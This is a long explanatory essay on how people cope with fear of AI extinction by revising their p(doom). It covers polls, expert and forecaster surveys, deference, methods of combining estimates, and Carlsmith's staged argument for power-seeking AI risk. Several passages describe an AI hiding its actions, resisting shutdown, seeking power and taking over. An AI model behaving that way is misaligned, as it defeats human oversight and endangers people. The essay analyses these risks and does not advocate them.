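# Revising one's estimate of AI catastrophe as a way to cope with fear

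## What does it mean to cope with fear of AI by revising one's estimate of doom?

Some people who fear that artificial intelligence (AI) will destroy humanity try to calm themselves by reconsidering how likely that is. They remind themselves that nobody can foresee where the technology will lead, that experts disagree, and that long arguments tend to fail at some step. If their estimate falls, their fear may fall too. Psychologists would call this coping, because it is an effort to manage distress. But it relies on a claim about the world, which may be false even if it brings relief. Sometimes the estimate should rise. Fear can make people overestimate the danger and hope can make them underestimate it, and someone trying to correct one error may make the other.

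### The September 2026 panic

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had earlier worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, his complaint was that the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure it operates under, not that it was fake.

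The next day Evan Hubinger publicly backed him. Hubinger leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, which works on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, as quoted in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). He put the chance of this at more than 10% within the next decade, one of many estimates researchers have given, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

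Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four earlier warnings of the same kind since 2023. Jan Leike's resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew roughly 1 million. Coxon's had passed 150 million when Fortune (2026) described a public left "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". Lichtenberg attributes the difference in views partly to timing, since American opinion had already turned against data centres that year. He also attributes it partly to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a belief grows more plausible to people because they keep encountering it, regardless of the evidence.

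A frightened reader who found out that week that the head of an alignment team puts the chance of extinction above 10% learned something new, though how much depends on how far such people deserve trust. Seeing the same post for the fortieth time added nothing. If a reader's estimate rose with every repost, bringing it part of the way back down is a correction. Lichtenberg adds that a cascade can carry a true warning as easily as a false one, so calling it "only a viral panic" doesn't justify dropping the estimate altogether.

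Therapists noticed the change too. Coleman (2026), in *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, collected their remarks from other newspapers in early October. Candice Thompson, a Silicon Valley therapist, told *The New York Times* that talking about fears of AI had become a regular part of her workday, and that she had never seen an existential threat like it in her career. Clients outside the technology industry also raised these fears. Mark Wilkes, in *Deseret News*, called the mood "techistential dread", meaning the vertigo of not knowing whether a new advance will help or hurt.

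These are impressions from two therapists, one of whom works where many of the companies are. Neither offered a count, and it is unclear how much of what they hear concerns extinction. In *‘I think I have AI anxiety’*, Blashki (2026), a clinician writing seven months before Coxon's post, described AI anxiety as a cluster of worries about jobs, surveillance, fake videos and much else. He thought that fears of an AI apocalypse were not everyday concerns for most people but surfaced when a dramatic story about AI was in the news. September fits that description fairly well. The patient who prompted his article had a persistent sense of unease, which Blashki did not consider clinical anxiety.

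### What the public believes, and how anxious it is

Pollsters have asked Americans whether AI will destroy humanity and, separately, how anxious they feel. Commentators often treat the two as the same, but a person can calmly expect a catastrophe or dread one they think is unlikely.

Poll results on whether people believe AI will destroy humanity depend heavily on the question asked. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 adults for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said it was somewhat or very likely. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports the magazine's poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026, in which 27% called extinction from AI likely. From 13 to 15 September that year, Public First asked 2,064 adults for POLITICO about the risk that advanced AI will "someday destroy humanity",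 and 63% saw at least a moderate risk.

SmarterArticles, which reports the YouGov and Public First results, takes the last of them as a sign that the September week increased belief. It may have, but these figures cannot establish that. Calling a risk moderate is a weaker claim than calling the event likely, and only 37% of respondents answered "significant" (20%) or "almost certain" (17%). The 27% from early summer also does not fit a rising trend between the other two results.

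The 17% chose an answer far more pessimistic than Hubinger's estimate, which was the one that had alarmed everyone. Some of them may have picked the strongest option to register disapproval, without really believing it. Any who did believe it would probably lower their estimate if they looked closely at what most worried researchers believe, whereas someone who had never considered the question might well raise theirs.

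The figures on distress come from other pollsters. In the American Psychiatric Association's *Annual Mental Health Poll Finds Americans Anxious About Current Events* (2026), 53% of 2,201 adults said they were somewhat or very anxious about the impact of emerging technology, including AI, up from 44% a year before. The match with YouGov's 53% is a coincidence. Morning Consult conducted the poll for the association in April, well before Coxon resigned, and the question covered all new technology and any kind of harm. More adults were anxious about current events and household bills, at 62% each.

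A survey that asked about AI by name found less anxiety. Wakefield Research surveyed 2,000 adults in March 2026 for Thriveworks, a therapy company. In Thriveworks' *2026 Pulse on Mental Health Report* (2026), 21% named the increasing use of AI as a source of anxiety, while 48% named personal finances and the cost of living. By late September, Thriveworks gave the figure as one American in four in KIRO 7's *Survey* (2026), an article that it wrote and a Seattle television station published. The article opens with AI-generated clutter and customer-service chatbots, and mentions existential dread later, in a list with job security and privacy. Worry in general is common. In Verasight's *Americans are anxious but few seek therapy* (2026), a July survey, 51% of adults felt worried, nervous or anxious at least once a week for any reason.

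There is no good count of the people who think AI may kill everyone and suffer from the thought. The closest evidence linking belief to concern comes from a poll by The Argument, which also asked voters for their two most important issues. Only 6% named AI. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and still left AI off their list. Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results for the magazine, argued that a danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. Voting priorities are a poor measure of distress, since a person can lie awake over extinction and still vote on the price of food. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that fear simply rises and falls with one's estimate of doom.

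### What a p(doom) figure measures

AI researchers use "p(doom)" as shorthand for the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Philosophers call this kind of estimate a credence, meaning the strength of a belief expressed as a probability. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

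Forecasters are well calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often things happen, so that about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance occurs. A weather forecaster can check this against years of rain, but nobody can check a single credence about an event that will happen at most once. The most anyone can do is examine the reasons for it and the record of the person who holds it. Recalibration here means revising a credence, up or down, so that it fits the evidence better.

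How much the definition and the time span matter is easiest to see with invented numbers. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, wrote in the week of the panic that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes the passage, which treats losing control and dying as separate events. Suppose, then, that someone gives a 30% chance to permanent disempowerment this century, meaning that humanity loses control of its future for good, whether or not anyone survives. Suppose she also thinks that half of those cases end in extinction, and that a third of the extinctions would come within ten years. Her credences are:

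- disempowerment this century: 30%
- extinction this century: 0.30 × 1/2 = 15%
- extinction within ten years: 0.15 × 1/3 = 5%

She could truthfully report any of the three as her p(doom). A listener who hears "30%" and pictures everybody dead within the decade thinks that outcome is six times as likely as she does, while one who is reassured by "5%" overlooks every later year and every future in which people survive but have no say in it.

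Published estimates are easy to confuse in the same way. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is for extinction within a decade. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger, has given 10–20% for extinction, and Axios reports no deadline for it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave 25% to things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. A reader who combines Amodei's percentage with Hubinger's outcome and deadline gets a 25% chance of extinction within a decade, an estimate neither man gave. Correcting this mistake will lower the reader's estimate without any self-deception.

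### From the news to the feeling

An estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe frightens people only after they judge what it means for them. The news first has to reach them and hold their attention, which may happen once or many times. They then judge how likely the outcome is, how bad, how near, and whether they or anyone else could do something about it. Psychologists call this judgement appraisal, and the emotion follows from it. The emotion pushes people to act, and if they search for more news, the sequence starts again.

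People reacted to the same few sentences in Hubinger's post with very different feelings, which shows how much the appraisal contributes. Inside an AI company, Axios observes, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Outside, people heard it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. Others suspected fear marketing from a company about to sell its shares to the public, and a person who believes that is more likely to feel contempt than dread. The writer Cal Newport took the post as a threat, and his *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* sounds more angry than afraid. Everyday experience probably also affects the appraisal, since most people find AI only modestly useful, like a cleverer search engine, according to Axios'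 *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

A person who wants to feel less afraid can intervene in this sequence by changing what they believe, how much attention they give the belief, or what they do about it. Blashki's advice to worried patients covers all three. He tells them to name the specific worry, because "AI" is too broad to be useful, and naming it is a first step towards examining the belief. He tells them to limit sensational coverage and rely on a few trusted sources, which changes how often the belief comes to mind but not its content. He also suggests supporting regulation and asking who is responsible when an organisation uses AI, which gives them something to do. In his experience as a clinician, anxiety usually eases once a concern is specific and people can act on it. But he is describing worries in general, and his observation is harder to apply to extinction because one person can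 do so little to prevent it.

Only the first of these interventions changes the estimate. Someone can stop reading X at night, or join a campaign, and still think the chance of extinction is 10%.

### Four ways of revising the estimate

People who try to change the belief itself tend to make one or more of four moves. The simplest is to stress how uncertain the estimates are. Hinton told CNN that "anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess". A frightened person can reasonably conclude that the 10% shouldn't be treated as a measurement, though a wild guess may also be too low.

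People revising their estimate can also draw on disagreement among experts. The estimates in Axios range from 99.99%, given by the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, down to that of Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, who thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Anyone who had heard only from the pessimists can learn from this range that some of these people must be badly wrong, though not which ones.

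A person can also look for weak points in the argument for doom. Before an AI could escape human control, it would have to become much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding what it does and resisting attempts to shut it down, and it would need access to systems in the real world. Any of these requirements might not be met, so someone who had accepted the argument whole may find that more has to go wrong than they had noticed. How much this should lower their estimate depends on how strongly the requirements are correlated and how many other ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

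The remaining way to revise an estimate is to replace a single number with a range, or with words such as "moderate" and "significant", which the Public First poll used. The person then no longer has the figure they kept returning to, but it is less clear whether this also changes what they believe.

None of the four moves is foolish, and each has defenders who aren't afraid. They are hard to judge because a person can make any of them, repeatedly, without learning anything new about AI. Two readers might both have believed on 9 September that there was a 30% chance of extinction within ten years, and both have lowered that to 8% by the weekend. One discovered that her 30% was someone's estimate for disempowerment over a century, and worked out what that implied. The other found the week unbearable and stopped reading at the first expert who sounded calm. Both may feel the same relief, but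 the second reader engaged in what psychologists call motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence so as to reach the conclusion one wants. His new estimate could still be accurate by luck. The central question about this kind of coping is therefore when people make the four moves because of the evidence and when they make them for comfort, and neither the new estimate nor the relief is enough to answer it.

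## How much should a worried person defer to pessimistic experts?

Few of the people frightened by Evan Hubinger's estimate could have checked it. Any who believed it did so largely in deference to him, because he leads an alignment team. To defer is to move one's credence towards another person's because of who they are, not because of their argument. People routinely defer to doctors and structural engineers, and usually they should. But AI experts disagree so widely about the risk of catastrophe that anyone who wants to defer must first choose whom to believe, and fear or hope can easily sway that choice.

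### What each group has estimated

The most frequently quoted survey is now three years old. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of the 2,778 who took part. On the most general wording of the question, which 1,321 of them answered, the median probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was 5%. The mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high answers.

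The team asked other randomly chosen respondents a narrower question about disasters that happen because humans cannot control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10%. A disaster with one particular cause can't be more likely than a disaster with any cause, so the added detail probably made the danger more vivid without giving anyone a reason to think it more likely.

In *FAQ*, a later defence of the survey's methods, Grace accepts that experts' predictions shift with the wording of the questions and that there is little reason to think them highly reliable. She defends the survey more firmly against the suspicion that worried researchers were keener to take part. Only 15% of the people she contacted did so. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined, objecting in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions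 took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Grace points out that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that respondents who had hardly ever thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. That is a good answer to the charge that alarmed people inflated the result, though it is slightly disconcerting that people who had barely considered the question gave the same figure as everyone else.

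More recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Superforecasters are people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. Most qualified by finishing in the top 2% in some year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute asked about a different event, in which AI directly causes more than 10% of humanity to die within a five-year period. Experts answered for a slow scenario, where AI in 2030 is still just a capable assistant, and for a rapid one, where it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. Their median estimate of the probability of this event by the end of the century was five times as high in the rapid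 scenario, so the slow-scenario figure shouldn't reassure anyone who expects fast progress.

People who work on AI risk gave the highest estimates of catastrophe of any professional group. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports answers from 59 people who attended an invitation-only summit in February 2026 on threats to humanity's survival. Their estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, with a mean of 34%.

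| Who answered, and when | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, autumn 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | none | 5% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| AI experts, May–June 2026, assuming slow progress | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% |
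| AI experts, May–June 2026, assuming rapid progress | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 10% |
| Superforecasters, May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2.4% |

No row in the table is about extinction alone, which is what most people who are afraid of AI have in mind. The safety leaders' question also covered nuclear war and pandemics. A future in which AI takes over but leaves everyone alive would count as doom under the questions put to the safety leaders and the AI researchers, but not under the forecasting panel's. The gap between 2.4% and 25% therefore reflects both disagreement about AI and differences between the questions.

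The estimates of well-known individuals vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Eliezer Yudkowsky at more than 95%, Dan Hendrycks at more than 80%, Holden Karnofsky at 50%, Yoshua Bengio at 20% and Vitalik Buterin at 10%. Such lists usually leave out how each person defined the outcome. Bengio's 2023 figure, as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), was for AI that "turns out catastrophic", which could mean several things.

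In the discussion below the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He also mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would lead to human extinction about a quarter of the time, possibly as much as 300 years later. Together, these estimates imply roughly a 9% chance that a takeover happens in the next decade and leads to extinction, which is still terrible but far below 35%.

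The word "catastrophe" can also mislead, because experts may use it for outcomes far short of the end of humanity. Noetel (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reports that 272 experts judged each of 24 risks from AI more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. According to an announcement of the study, *New paper*, such an outcome could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses.

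### How a borrowed estimate forms

A person who follows AI in the news hears a skewed sample of researchers' views. Hubinger's estimate spread because it was alarming. A colleague who puts the risk at 0.5% has little reason to post about it, and few people would share the post. Anyone who judges expert opinion by what reaches them will therefore think experts are more pessimistic than they are, even if every post is honest.

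Something similar happens when people choose careers. Suppose 1,000 students read the case for AI catastrophe, and 600 come away with an estimate of 1%, 300 with 10% and 100 with 40%. People who find the case weak mostly choose other work, so say 6 of the 600 become AI safety researchers, along with 30 of the 300 and 60 of the 100. The median estimate was 1% among all the students but is 40% among the 96 who joined the field, although none of them has learned anything since reading the case. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how large the real effect is. It can also work in the opposite direction, because people who think AI is too dangerous to build may avoid careers in building it, which would make AI researchers as a whole look calmer.

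Pessimistic and less pessimistic forecasters can have quite different backgrounds, as a 2022 forecasting tournament illustrates. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes how 170 people, about half superforecasters and half experts on particular risks, made forecasts alone, discussed them within their own group, then debated in mixed groups and revised. They typically spent dozens of hours on this but still ended far apart. The experts gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 and the superforecasters 1%, as one of the organisers explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Of the experts, 42% had been to a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This suggests that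 many of the experts had heard the same arguments from the same people, though it doesn't make them wrong.

When people share their sources, their agreement is worth less. If *n* people give estimates whose errors all have the same correlation *ρ* with one another, the average of their estimates is only as informative as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. For forty researchers and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to 40 / 20.5, or about two. Adding more researchers of the same kind would never raise it above two. Nobody has measured the correlation for estimates of AI risk, but it is surely well above zero.

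Critics raised this point about the safety leaders' summit. One commented on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a cluster of ideas, told them to read memos by the central figures in that cluster, and then polled them. An organiser agreed that this had some effect, but thought it was smaller than the critic implied because many attendees had probably formed their views long before and may have answered before reading any memos.

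Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the general question from the 2023 survey to 241 AI models. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. Surveys, experts or forecasters were mentioned in 18% of the models' explanations, and Kauk concludes that the models are probably not making independent judgements. A frightened person who asks five chatbots and gets about 10% from each has mostly consulted the published human estimates again, without seeing how much the researchers disagreed.

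*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a March 2026 Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him for about 35, and then the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed the survey both before and after. They answered much the same question as the AI researchers of 2023, but they were told to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, and they picked a band instead of writing a number. Over about an hour, the median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band.

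Most people didn't change their estimate. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, and this group also gained the most confidence. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered theirs.

The high starting estimates are weak evidence of what the public thinks, because these people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. The change in their estimates is more interesting. Kestin and Soares take the rise in confidence as a sign that people really updated their beliefs. That may be so, but an hour with a persuasive speaker would raise both belief and confidence whether or not he was right. Kestin put counterarguments to Soares, but nobody on stage was there to defend a low estimate. The study also had no comparison group or follow-up.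 A newcomer who left at 70% has good reason to spend an equally serious hour with a sceptic before adopting that number.

### Do the worried know something others don't?

None of this shows that the pessimists are wrong. Volcanologists are probably more worried about a given volcano than the people who live on its slopes. The field no doubt attracts people who find volcanoes alarming, but volcanologists also know more about volcanoes. The same could be true of AI safety researchers.

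*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience or training in machine learning, out of 1,090 emailed, and found that their beliefs tended to cluster. Some saw AI as a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and that people can always switch off. Others saw future AI as an agent that would develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The split was less complete than the public debate suggests, since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% also thought such risks were generally overstated.

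The least worried respondents knew least about AI safety. Field asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. In his results, 63% had never heard the term or had only heard it, but he writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of it, which doesn't fit. He infers that work on AI safety should begin by explaining its basic concepts, assuming that ignorance keeps people calm.

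Knowing more about AI safety may make people more worried, but worry also leads people to read about it. The concepts on Field's list come from the writings of people who were already worried, so those who share the worry are more likely to know them, just as a theologian knows more terms for the attributes of God than an atheist does. About a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship programme, and they knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning. A better test is whether well-informed sceptics become more worried after hearing the whole case.

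In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well, but they remained far apart. Most of the disagreement was not about what would happen by 2030, so the next few years may not settle it. The result is fairly strong evidence against the idea that sceptics simply haven't understood the arguments, but it is poor evidence of what superforecasters in general believe, because the institute had recruited these ones for their scepticism.

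Superforecasters have a weakness too, because they earned their reputation on questions about politics and economics that resolved within months or a few years. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that later happened, while experts gave 24.6%. Both groups underestimated the pace of AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more despite their better general record.

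By spring 2026, superforecasters expected faster AI progress than experts did, at least on one measure. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. In the survey that followed, the institute asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster put it at 70%, the median expert at 62% and the public at 35%. Superforecasters still think it very unlikely that AI will kill a tenth of humanity, and their past underestimation of AI progress can't fully explain this, because they now expect both fast progress and serious accidents.

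### Modesty and its critics

Gregory Lewis made the best-known case for deferring in *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* (2017). He argues that people should believe roughly what a consensus of well-informed experts would believe, and should give their own opinion no more weight than that of a stranger with the same knowledge and ability, because an opinion is no more likely to be right for being one's own. Lewis distinguishes how a question looks to a person from what they should believe all things considered. The first is often called an inside view, and is the estimate they reach from arguments and models they have examined themselves. An all-things-considered estimate adjusts it for other people's opinions and for the chance that they have made a mistake themselves. Someone can therefore find an argument for doom completely convincing and still reasonably think catastrophe much less likely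 than the argument seems to imply.

Yudkowsky attacked this kind of modesty in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He argues that experts can go wrong together when nobody who could correct the mistake would gain from doing so. His main example is the Bank of Japan, whose monetary policy he thought was plainly too tight at a time when a modest person would have assumed that central bankers knew best. The argument has some force for AI, because many of the experts work for companies that could gain or lose a lot of money depending on the answer. But applying it requires the ability to recognise which experts are failing and why, and being frightened doesn't give anyone that ability. The argument also doesn't support deferring to Yudkowsky instead of the consensus.

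In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel wrote that he thought many people had raised their estimates partly out of respect for Yudkowsky, and that his record of dramatic forecasts didn't justify it. For example, around the turn of the century, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by about 2010 and probably destroy humanity. Citing that forecast is a little harsh, since he was about twenty when he made it, and he was also early in seeing that advanced AI deserved serious attention. But his record is still relevant to how much people should defer to him, although it doesn't weaken any arguments they can check for themselves.

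Many people compromise. An employee of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, writing in a personal capacity on an online forum, found the arguments of very worried AI specialists fairly persuasive but lowered the resulting estimate because of doubts about the specialists' social environment. The commenter called this "defer at a discount" and arrived at a figure near 5%, but pointed out that if everyone discounts the pessimists, the pessimists have a reason to exaggerate. The method also risks discounting twice, because an expert's published figure may already allow for other people's doubts.

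Another commenter suspected that people say 5% when they can't rule something out, since hardly anyone says 0.1%. Grace describes an experiment by other researchers that gives this some support. They first showed people examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than usual. Grace notes that nobody seems to have repeated the result. She also notes that researchers who have thought hard about advanced AI give slightly higher figures than those who haven't, which is the opposite of what one would expect if thinking harder about the risk lowered people's estimates.

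For someone with no special knowledge of AI, Lewis seems to me a good authority to cite for distrusting a single expert, but not for deferring to experts completely.

 

A worried person who knows little about AI does better to rely on the estimates of broad groups than on those of the most frightening or most soothing individual. Those groups mostly put the chance of an AI catastrophe between 1% and 10%, and specialists in AI risk put it higher. Deferring to them would lower an estimate of 60% absorbed from a few vivid posts and raise an estimate of zero.

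### One attempt to combine the estimates

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, who says he has no technical expertise, has twice published his attempt to turn an inside view into an all-things-considered estimate. In the 2026 version he went through a list of claims that would each undercut the case for doom, such as that human-level AI isn't coming soon, gave each a probability, and arrived at an inside view of 42.22%. He then looked at the superforecasters, whose median for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88%. He trusted them more than himself and gave them 60% of the weight:

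0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

The arithmetic is correct, but the superforecasters' estimate barely affects this kind of average. If they had given a probability of exactly zero, he would still have ended at 16.9%.

Another common method averages the log-odds, meaning the logarithm of the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. With the same weights:

- his inside view: ln(0.4222 / 0.5778) = −0.31
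- the superforecasters: ln(0.0088 / 0.9912) = −4.72
- weighted average: 0.4 × (−0.31) + 0.6 × (−4.72) = −2.96

Converting −2.96 back into a probability gives about 4.9%. That is less than a third of the earlier answer, even though the inputs and weights haven't changed.

The better rule depends on what the weights mean. If the writer thinks his own model has a 40% chance of being correct and the superforecasters' has a 60% chance, the ordinary average is the right one. If he thinks both are imperfect estimates based on much the same evidence, averaging the log-odds makes more sense, though it gives enormous influence to anyone who claims to be nearly certain. He admits that his weight is largely arbitrary and that he could have adjusted logarithmically instead.

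Neither result is quite a p(doom), because the two inputs are probabilities of different events. The superforecasters' figure is for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, which humanity might survive and recover from. The writer's figure is for doom, which, broadly defined, need not involve any deaths. The results also depend on the deadline: using the superforecasters' 2.4% for 2100 instead of their 0.88% for 2050 raises the ordinary average only to 18.3%, but raises the log-odds average from 4.9% to 8.7%.

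His first attempt, in June 2025, had produced a much lower estimate. He multiplied his inside view by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters were sceptical, and by 0.6 because AI developers and governments seemed unworried, which together come to 0.09. The result appears as 2.76% in one copy of the post and as 3.38% in the sequel. Both use the same discount, but the inside view is 30.63% in the first and 37.5% in the second.

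Both figures are wrong because he applied what he called Bayes factors to the probability instead of the odds. A Bayes factor measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. The correct calculation gives 3.8% from the lower inside view and 5.1% from the higher. His method could never have produced more than 9%, even if he had started out certain of doom.

By 2026 he had rejected most of the discount, for reasons of varying quality. He now thought, fairly, that it was wrong to class leading AI scientists with religious prophets and cranks. He also argued that the absence of past extinctions proves nothing, because nobody would survive to confirm a correct prediction of one. That is true of extinction, but many of the failed prophecies were of famines and tyrannies, which would have left survivors to confirm them. Finally, he decided he had been naive to read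 the silence of companies and officials as a sign of safety, and by then many of them were no longer silent.

He kept using the superforecasters' forecasts but trusted them less, noting that they had given AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. He could have added that his original 0.12% came from the adversarial collaboration, whose organisers had deliberately picked sceptics.

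His estimate thus rose fivefold in a year when AI advanced very quickly, but those advances account for little of the rise. Applying his old discount to his new inside view gives 3.8%, and applying his new average to his old inside view gives 15.5%. Whichever change we count first, what he learned about AI added less than two percentage points. The rest came from changing how much he deferred to other people and the rule he used to do it.

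## Do deep uncertainty and long chains of argument justify a lower estimate?

The forum writer reached an inside-view estimate of 42.22% by judging one claim after another, and anyone who doesn't want to borrow an estimate has to do something similar. Whether doing this justifies a lower estimate depends on how the parts of the case for doom fit together and how high the estimate was at the start.

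### How a chain loses probability

A conclusion that depends on several claims all being true can't be more likely than the least likely of them, and is usually much less likely. Its probability is that of the first claim, multiplied by that of the second given the first, then by that of the third given the first two, and so on.

The best-known calculation of this kind for AI is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joe Carlsmith, who was then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how power over people would help those plans. He split the case for a catastrophe by 2070 into six claims, each assuming that the earlier ones are true. The right-hand columns of the table show the effect of raising the first five probabilities by ten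 percentage points.

| Claim | Carlsmith's credence | Running product | Ten points higher | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | 75% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 67.5% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 50% | 33.8% |
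| Some seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 75% | 25.3% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power to them | 40% | 5.4% | 50% | 12.7% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 95% | 12.0% |

Carlsmith thought four of the six claims were more likely than not, but his overall estimate was still about 5%. Someone whose estimate was 60% because the whole story sounded plausible can learn from this that a story can be unlikely even when each step is plausible.

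Small changes in these probabilities change the result a lot, though. Few people could justify choosing 75% over 65% for any of these claims, but adding ten points to each of five claims more than doubles the result, and subtracting ten points from each reduces it to 1.8%. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures, he got anything from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. He asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly", and a year later he had raised his own estimate to more than 10%. He also regarded the 5% as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the claims were false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive.

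### Does splitting the argument understate the risk?

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy* (2016) that this style of reasoning is a trap. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and put his overall chance at about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that Trump would pass the other two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

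Yudkowsky finds three mistakes in such calculations. People don't revise their picture of the world enough when they imagine the earlier stages coming true. They forget that there may be other ways to reach the outcome. And they tend to give middling probabilities, so a long enough list will make anything look unlikely. A later and milder account, *Multiple stage fallacy*, concedes that Silver's low starting figure may have been reasonable, but says he was wrong to assume that Trump, after getting through four stages, would still have no better than an even chance at each remaining one.

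An invented case shows how large the first mistake can be. Suppose a disaster requires four things to go wrong, and nobody knows whether the people in charge are careful or careless. If they are careful, each thing has a 10% chance of going wrong, and if they are careless, 90%. With even odds between the two, each failure has a 50% chance when considered alone, and multiplying 50% by itself four times gives 6%. The correct answer is

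½ × 0.9⁴ + ½ × 0.1⁴ = 33%

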